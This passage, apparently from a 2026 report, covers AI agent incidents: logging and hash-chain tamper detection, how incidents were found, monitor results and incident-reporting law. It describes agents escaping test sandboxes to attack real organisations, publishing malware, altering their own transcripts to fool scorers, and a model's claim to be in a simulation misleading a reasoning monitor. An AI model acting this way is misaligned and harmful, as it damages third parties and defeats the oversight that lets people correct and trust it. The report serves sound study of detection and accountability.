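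Developers also worry about trade secrets, since a model's reasoning can reveal how the company trained it. In the July case, OpenAI let the outside investigators read unredacted transcripts. Their private report to OpenAI contained over 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but the company limited the public version to 30 and had the investigators paraphrase some others.

Finally, a complete log is an attractive target for attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues list authentication tokens, which work like passwords, among the fields to document. If a company copied working tokens into its logs, anyone who stole the logs could use the tokens. A safer log would record a label that identifies each token the agent used but does not give access to anything. Reports based on logs create another risk, because an attacker could cause an incident at a company that has a duty to report,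 hoping the report will expose confidential information.

### Keeping less and restricting access

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation needs the logs. They cite the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. They also suggest keeping logs longer for agents in riskier settings, such as agents that help with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's account, or read material about weapons.

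A company can also vary how long it keeps different parts of a log. The food company might use a scheme like this one:

| Records | Kept for | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Times, versions, permissions, tools and amounts | Several years | Accounts staff and auditors |
| Full text, including reasoning | Six months | Named investigators, whose own access the company logs |
| Full text of any run under investigation | Until the case closes | The same investigators and, where the law allows, a regulator |

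This approach works only if somebody notices the incident before the first period ends. OpenAI's agents first attacked the package service on May 8, and OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, 73 days later. A 30-day rule would have deleted the May 8 records in early June unless someone had already marked them for keeping, while a six-month rule would have kept them long enough.

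Some customers have agreements under which OpenAI or Anthropic stores none of their data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, but suggest that strict rules on who qualifies for these agreements could make misuse less likely. Customers can keep their own logs, but may not have access to everything the developer could have recorded, such as the model's full chain of thought.

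Restricting access to logs addresses much of the concern about trade secrets and some of the concern about privacy, because a company need not publish everything it stores. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in the incident report and giving investigators fuller versions on request. An agent's developer could also give the fuller versions to the independent auditors that, according to Johnson, the October guidance encourages companies to work with. OpenAI's arrangement with Wijk and colleagues followed roughly this pattern, although OpenAI chose the investigators, set the scope and could redact non-public information.

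### How a hash chain reveals tampering

After a mistake, a company, an employee or an agent may try to rewrite the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the text gives a different one.

Each new hash in the chain depends on the new log entry and the hash before it:

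hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. The chain begins with an agreed starting value, h₀.

As an example, one number stands for each of the four entries in the payment log, and h₀ is 0 to keep the arithmetic small. The toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry's number, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder.

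| Entry | Number | Calculation before dividing by 997 | Hash (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request to pay invoice 447 | 447 | 31 × 0 + 447 = 447 | 447 |
| 2. Search returns 2 suppliers | 2 | 31 × 447 + 2 = 13,859 | 898 |
| 3. Payment to account 315 | 315 | 31 × 898 + 315 = 28,153 | 237 |
| 4. Bank confirmation 860 | 860 | 31 × 237 + 860 = 8,207 | 231 |

Suppose an employee tries to hide the mistake by changing the account in entry 3 from 315 to 206. The third hash becomes 128 instead of 237. Because the fourth hash depends on the third, it becomes 840 instead of 231, even though nobody touched entry 4. Deleting entry 2 would also change the final hash, to 515.

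The toy function has only 997 possible results, so someone could try false entries until one gave the right result. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

The chain alone does not prevent an employee who controls the whole log from changing entry 3, recalculating the later hashes and presenting a consistent chain that ends in 840. The company therefore needs to give the original final hash, 231, to someone the employee cannot influence, such as an auditor or a customer. An auditor can hold the hash without seeing the log or learning anything about the payment. If there is a later dispute, the auditor recalculates the chain from the log and compares the result with 231.

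If the company hands over a hash only once a day, an intruder could rewrite that day's entries before the next handover. Agents can do a great deal in a day, so a system that runs them needs much shorter intervals.

*Halo-record* (Mirko Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source audit trail for AI agents that uses a hash chain. The vendor runs the trail but cannot edit it, and the customer can verify it. This is useful when the vendor might want to play down its agent's mistakes.

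Hash chains can also coexist with privacy rules. Deleting an entry would normally break the chain, but a company can chain a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself. It can then erase the text, keep the hash and still verify the rest. If an entry is short, such as an account number, someone could recover it by hashing every possible value until one matched the stored hash. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and erasing that number along with the text.

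### What a hash chain cannot prove

If the original final hash is safe, a matching chain shows that nobody has changed the log since the company handed that hash over. It does not show that the entries were true. If faulty software recorded a payment to account 206 when the money went to account 315, the chain would still match.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an action that never entered the log. Suppose the agent made a payment that bypassed the logging software. The four entries would still produce 231, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. Only another source, such as the bank statement, would expose the missing payment. The chain also cannot restore an entry that somebody has changed, so the company needs a second copy of the log.

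This is why the record must be made outside the agent's control. An agent that can write to its own log can leave things out or add false entries before the log is hashed. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents may manipulate logs if someone has programmed or compromised them to do so. The July incident suggests that agents may also do it without an attacker. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their set showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases they saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

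Some of those agents realised that they could edit or delete logs inside their own working environments, and correctly concluded that these were not the main records. OpenAI's main transcripts were harder to change, but agents still made some entries false. A developer therefore needs to protect both the log's storage and the components that supply information to it.

A practical design would record the same event in several places. The model's servers can store its reasoning, the payment system can record what it received, and a network gateway can log every connection. To hide an action, an agent would have to falsify all of these records consistently. Records held by another organisation are especially useful. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, and Wijk and colleagues found support for that date in OpenAI's transcripts.

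### How good were the records from July?

The transcripts in the July investigation included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them instead and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Since OpenAI could retrieve these, its systems probably held other exact times, and the difficulty was linking them to the transcripts. Investigators need exact times to work out which agent influenced another. If two agents suggested the same attack a minute apart, a two-minute error could reverse their apparent order.

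The transcripts also had gaps. To measure them, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the action behind each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, though with a sample of 100 the true figure could be several percentage points higher or lower. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, partly because the agents' environments had reset, and some seem to have ended early.

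The selection of records also mattered. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a later visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. They substantially revised their report as the data improved. A developer with good logs can therefore still mislead outsiders, even unintentionally, by choosing too narrow a set of records.

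The most worrying finding is that agents had deliberately altered tool-call entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The investigators expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their automated search missed some known cases. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently good forgery might be impossible to detect from the transcript.

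The message board raises a similar doubt. By the time OpenAI copied its contents on July 20, agents had gained access that probably let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially changed the board, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had stored a hash of the board somewhere safe on July 13, it could have checked whether anyone later changed the messages already posted.

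These flaws do not seriously threaten the main findings. Missing a tenth of the activity would not change the finding that hundreds of agents took part in the attack rather than a handful, and the messages and transcripts support the same general account. The records are much weaker evidence that something did not happen, because a gap of a few minutes could contain the only successful attempt to delete a log.

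### What a chain of thought can and cannot show

Chains of thought gave the investigators most of their evidence about why the agents acted as they did. Network logs could show that an agent had reached Hugging Face, but not that it knew this was outside its task. Ezell and colleagues describe an earlier test in which one of OpenAI's agents openly planned, in its chain of thought, to cheat by skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass.

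A chain of thought records what the model wrote, which may be wrong about the world. In July, agents reasoned at length about how to get past a check that would read their transcripts and reject improper solutions, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The reasoning helps explain the agents' behavior, but an investigator who took it as a description of OpenAI's systems would have been misled.

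The log may also misrepresent the model's reasoning, because, as Ezell and colleagues note, what a model writes does not always match the process that produced its answer. They cite research showing that training can make this worse. When developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. A developer who wants useful logs therefore has a reason not to train models to make their reasoning look good. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and think this may be one reason the agents showed little tendency to disguise theirs. Models might also be less candid if they expect someone to judge their reasoning.

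Investigators can sometimes test a stated reason. In the payment example, the agent wrote that it chose account 315 because that record was more recent. The company could restore the same version of the model, repeat the task many times with the dates swapped, and see which account the agent chooses. If it still usually picks account 315, the date was probably not the real reason, and changing how the agent handles dates would not fix the fault.

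## How are AI incidents noticed, and how late?

In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during a test. Anthropic learned of this in August, when it scanned the transcript.

Incidents are noticed in four main ways. A live monitor may raise an alert, the developer may find the incident later in its logs, a victim may notice something wrong, or an outsider, such as a researcher or tester, may report it.

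### Four ways to find out

Live monitoring usually catches incidents fastest. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents then took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to the technical report, as quoted by Willison, there were 19 such actions between July 25 and 28, across 122 attempts, and the agents' efforts failed. Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour of discovering the activity on July 28.

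SC Media reports that ordinary security software at AISI detected data leaving a test environment through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then halted all its evaluations and suspended access to four models. It had no AI monitor checking every action as it happened, so the agents had up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI listed the lack of such a monitor among the factors that contributed to the incident.

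Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before the summer the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. A review of a random 10% of transcripts has a 90% chance of missing an incident that happened in a single run, even if it detects every incident in the sample. Three of Anthropic's four incidents happened in single runs.

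Victims have a strong reason to look for incidents. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents about a week before OpenAI connected them to the break-in. But Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations affected by its first known incidents, and neither had detected anything.

Some actions give a victim almost nothing to detect. In July an Anthropic model filled in the Philadelphia police's online form for tips about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case". A detective would expect that sentence on a tip form, so would have little reason to suspect that an AI model wrote it.

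Outsiders sometimes see what both the developer and the victim have missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a tip that Anthropic received in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. This was misuse by people, so it was not a control incident. The contractors' access had been open for several weeks by the time Anthropic learned of it, and Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes.

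A public report can also prompt another company to check its own records. Willison noted at the time that OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to do so.

### What Claude did in four tests

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the incidents involved test environments from Irregular, an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

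Of the incidents Anthropic identified in July, the one with the most serious impact involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, the model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a fuller assessment on September 9, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report had not mentioned the deletion.

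Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely test new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

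An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The fourth incident was the January one, in which the early Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Each of these attacks involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the internet at around its 30th action and published the package at around its 1,400th, so an alert about the connection would have left plenty of time to stop the run.

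### Three searches of the same company's logs

Anthropic began its review on Thursday, July 23. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its report on July 30.

The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of these runs, about one in 23,500, were part of the three incidents. Few people would find runs that rare by reading transcripts at random, but the search took about a day once Anthropic had a specific question.

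The search was also incomplete. To move quickly, Anthropic had AI agents look for the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set, which contained the January incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Preparing for the outside investigation therefore helped to uncover an incident before METR had started work.

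Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included training environments, the logs of agents that other agents had started, and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that detects only 80% of such incidents would still have a 41% chance of finding all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), assuming independent detections. Anthropic also knew what the four cases looked like when it designed the search. The first stage could miss agents that attack their developer's internal systems, as OpenAI's did in July, because such attacks may leave no sign of internet access.

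Anthropic's large search also did not find every less serious incident. Anthropic published the results on September 9 but did not detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police until late September. The search may not have covered that run, or may have classified an ordinary web form as harmless.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have noticed the break-ins earlier. Thousands of connections from a supposedly sealed environment should stand out in a network log. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected outbound traffic before July 23, whether the companies had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. The office complained that Anthropic's previous reply had not addressed the question.

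### How many false alarms would reach people?

The first stage of the large search flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts (1.9%). That was still too many for people to read, so the staff's workload depended on how often the second stage wrongly flagged harmless transcripts.

The table below uses assumed error rates for the second stage. It also assumes that this stage flags all seven runs involved in the four incidents, that a person needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, and that a working year has 1,800 hours.

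| Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | False alarms | False alarms per real run | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92,000 | About 13,100 | 8.5 years of one person's work |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | About 1,300 | 10 months |
| 0.01% | 920 | About 130 | 4 weeks |

Because real cases are so rare here, a monitor that correctly clears 99% of harmless transcripts would still give reviewers about 13,100 false alarms for every real case. Without the first stage, the same monitor would produce 4.8 million false alarms.

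The calculation is somewhat pessimistic. False alarms often resemble one another, so a reviewer who recognises one harmless test can dismiss thousands of runs of it together. Staff can also read the most severe alerts first. But reviewers who dismiss alerts in groups may miss a real incident that looks like the harmless runs around it.

Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and people decide what to do about each flag. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer than they should have been. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

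Some detective controls avoid most of this problem. If a test environment is meant to have no internet connection, any successful outside connection should trigger an alert, without anyone having to interpret a long transcript. This rule would have applied to all four of Anthropic's incidents, but it would not have helped in AISI's test, where agents were allowed online and the security tools had to pick out a suspicious type of traffic.

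A developer can also tolerate more false alarms when stopping a run does little harm. Anthropic's new live classifier looks for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly obtain internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. After a mistaken stop, a test can usually just be rerun, but the same mistake could cause serious problems if an agent were halfway through moving a customer's database.

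### Would Anthropic's newer monitors have caught these cases?

Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of the incidents to see what each would have done. The results mainly cover the three incidents it disclosed in July.

| Monitor | When it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Before an action takes effect | Reliably caught these behaviors |
| Hacking classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 | While the model is running | Would have blocked all three incidents |
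| Auto-mode classifiers, used in products such as Claude Code | Before a risky action | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read chains of thought | After the run | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The failure in the last row involved the incident that worried Anthropic most. The monitor was designed to find sabotage and extreme recklessness, but Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim. Publishing malware in a simulation would harm nobody, so the monitor did not treat the run as serious.

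Anthropic's other experiments show how misleading the model's reasoning was. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. The monitor could see the evidence in the log, but it also read the model's long series of explanations for why that evidence didn't count.

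The Mythos 5 case is harder for a monitor than the case of OpenAI's agents because Mythos 5 gave a wrong account of where it was and whom it might hurt, while OpenAI's agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Anthropic has some doubt about whether Mythos 5's account was entirely genuine, but the monitor would have failed either way.

One possible remedy is a second monitor that sees only the actions and their results. Judging by the 79% figure, such a monitor would have had a good chance of noticing that the internet was real. The figure doesn't measure how many false alarms it would raise. Hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so the monitor might mistake many simulated companies for real ones.

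Checking whether an agent is contacting anything outside its permitted scope may work better than trying to judge what is real. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to give monitors the scope of each exercise, including the permitted targets and network boundaries. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope, so even a careful monitor would have had to guess.

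The replay has the same weaknesses as OpenAI's tests of its guardrails. Anthropic built some of the monitors with hindsight, and the hacking classifiers would have blocked the assigned task. Three incidents are also too few to estimate a detection rate.

### How long did it take?

An incident has several important dates: when it happened, when the developer detected it, when the victim heard about it, and when the public did. Hoefer (2026) makes a similar point in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describing the Philadelphia tip as running on at least three different clocks.

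That tip was one of several smaller incidents that came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four types: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing restrictions on data, and bypassing limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities, but the Philadelphia police issued their own statement the same day.

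Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, dates the tip to July 18, citing a local television station, and adds that it does not seem to have diverted police resources. CBS News (2026), in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7.

In another test, Anthropic asked a model to complete a practice version of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one in May and 19 in August, and that the department had processed none of them when the problem was discovered.

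*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta also report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

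The table lists these cases alongside the larger ones. All dates are in 2026. The Medicare and Gemini entries are based on Fischer and Presta's commentary, which mostly describes the delays as intervals.

| Case | Happened | Developer or tester detected it | Victim told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
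| Anthropic's three other test incidents | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October 9 | By October 9 | October 9 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | October 9 |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20 | Victim noticed first, by July 13 | July 16, by the victim |
| AISI's hacking test | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | After July 28 | August 4 |
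| Medicare statistics portal | – | – | About a month after detection | By September 23 |
| Gemini enters three companies | – | – | – | Nearly two months later |

Anthropic was slow to notice incidents but fairly quick to tell people about them. It took between six and eight months to find the January incident and about ten weeks to find the false tip. After finding the first three incidents, it began notifying victims within three days and informed the public within six days. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI delayed telling the victim after it had detected the incident, when it already had the information the Australian government needed.

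These problems need different remedies. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened OpenAI's month of silence, but it would not have helped with the January break-in, because Anthropic did not know about it. Better monitoring would have helped Anthropic but made little difference to OpenAI's notice to Australia.

Late detection also gave failures time to recur. All four of Anthropic's test incidents happened in environments built by the same partner, and all involved an internet connection that should not have been open. If Anthropic had caught the first incident in January, it might have found the faulty configuration before the next one in April. Similarly, the visa application in May was followed by 19 in August, which suggests that nobody had noticed the first or that nobody had fixed its cause.

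Telling people quickly can conflict with telling them accurately. OpenAI later apologised to Australia and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Anthropic published within a week, but its first report missed an incident and described the others as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Anthropic later concluded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Victims can often act on much less information than the public report needs. A company can change its passwords as soon as it knows an agent has them, even if nobody yet understands why the agent acted as it did.

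The dates support only limited conclusions about AI incidents in general. One reason is that detection dates depend partly on when companies decided to look. Anthropic found its first three incidents on the same day, although the earliest dated from April and Casar's office places another in June. If OpenAI had disclosed its own incident a month later, Anthropic's delays might have been a month longer, even though the incidents would have been no harder to detect.

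The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found, which have the longest delays. This makes the delays for recent incidents look shorter than they should. A break-in from November 2026 could appear in a table compiled in early December only if someone had detected and disclosed it within about five weeks, while one from January could have gone unnoticed for ten months and still be included. The average delay could therefore appear to fall over the year even if detection had not become faster.

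Readers also cannot use the table to rank the companies. Anthropic appears most often partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, including some events with little effect on anyone. A developer that kept poor logs and never searched them would not appear.

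## Which incidents must developers report by law, and how soon?

Throughout 2026, AI developers mostly decided for themselves when to disclose what their agents had done. Laws in California and the EU already limit that freedom, and laws in New York and Illinois will from January 2027. But these laws mostly cover events that have already killed or injured someone or caused very large losses. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

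### The rules compared

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
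| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities | New York: $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
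| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authority | None until the rules apply |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules (in force since November 2025) | Network operators | Serious cybersecurity incident | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Internet regulator, or sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | Set by existing cybersecurity law |

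*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, explains which developers the first and third rows cover. California's law applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵. California's penalty clause applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers must still report, but they face no fine under that clause if they don't.

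The EU's exact deadlines come from its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way. Under the Code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Disruption probably has a shorter deadline than death because a quick warning can still limit the damage.

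The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that they did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents. Because of the postponement, Article 73 has little to apply to in practice yet.

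*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identified only China and the EU as having mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's cybersecurity rules have by far the shortest deadlines in the table, but they require whoever runs the affected network to report. In a case like the July break-in, that would mainly be the victim, not the developer whose agents attacked it.

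### What is a critical safety incident?

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. An event must fit one of four clauses:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
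3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes a catastrophic risk as one that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The final law also counts serious injuries towards the 50.

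The first three clauses all require harm to have occurred. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first clause until someone was hurt. Loss of control without an injury does not satisfy the third clause either.

The 24-hour rule does not fill this gap, because it covers only critical safety incidents that could imminently kill or badly injure someone, according to the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it. The event must therefore already fit one of the four clauses. If an agent had escaped its developer's control and was interfering with a hospital's equipment but had not yet hurt a patient, the third clause would not apply. SB 53 would then not require any report unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

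### Did California's law cover the Hugging Face break-in?

The break-in injured nobody and caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena considered that clause's conditions in July and found each uncertain.

They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence for deception is stronger now that Wijk and colleagues have found altered transcripts. But the agents' apparent target was an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". Many of the agents also wrote openly about the attack in their chains of thought.

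The exception for tests probably does not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking only against assigned targets in a closed environment, not against a real company.

The most difficult condition is that the incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen list autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the risks that SB 53 tells large developers to manage, and the break-in involved both. However, the law covers those behaviors only when they could cause mass casualties or enormous losses. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in was far from causing harm on that scale, though agents that can take over a well-defended company's servers could arguably do the same to a hospital network. The statute does not specify how direct the link between an incident and catastrophic harm has to be.

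California officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had reported the same conclusion in the week OpenAI disclosed the incident.

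In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

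Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the fourth clause is circular. To know whether it must report, a developer has to establish whether its model practised deception and what this implies about catastrophic risk, but incident reports are supposed to help the government answer those same questions. The developer also makes the first judgement alone and has an interest in deciding that the clause does not apply.

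### What a report has to contain

Even if SB 53 had applied, it would have required very little information. The developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and must say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

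The EU's Code of Practice is much more demanding. A signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. The signatory must keep its documentation for at least five years.

The July dates show how the deadlines would have worked if all these laws had been in force and had applied. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

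| Rule | Report due |
|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | July 23 |
| EU Code of Practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | July 25 |
| California, 15 days | August 4 |
| EU Code of Practice, final report, if the incident ended with the last shutdown on July 29 | September 27 |

OpenAI told the public on July 21, before any of these dates. But it took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare portal breach, which would have been too late for every initial deadline in the table.

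California might also learn about dangerous behavior inside a company from the company's own risk assessments. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A careful assessment at OpenAI would probably discuss the break-in. But the duty covers only assessments the company has made, and Arnold and Llerena warn that a rule of this kind can give companies an incentive to assess less, or less rigorously.

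### What is a serious incident in the EU?

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- someone's death, or serious damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- an infringement of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights
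- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition also depends on realised harm, but its thresholds are lower than California's. One seriously ill person is enough, while California's second clause requires more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The word "indirectly" also widens the definition, since an agent that gave a hospital the wrong dose could fall under the first item even if a nurse administered the drug. But DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

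The break-in does not fit the definition easily, and Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it. The break-in harmed nobody's health. Even if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, the company repaired its systems, so the disruption was not irreversible. The third item might apply if the agents copied personal data in breach of EU data protection law. The fourth depends on whether stolen private code and the cost of rebuilding servers amount to "serious harm to property".

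The best argument for a duty to report comes from outside Article 3(49). The European Commission's guidelines say that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives signatories five days to report serious breaches. Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding. Kodama and Chen's example of such a breach is the theft of model weights, which is a failure of the developer's own security. It is less clear that the category includes an attack by the developer's agents on somebody else. But OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own servers, which looks more like the breach the Code describes.

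Unlike Fischer and Presta, Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the break-in was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

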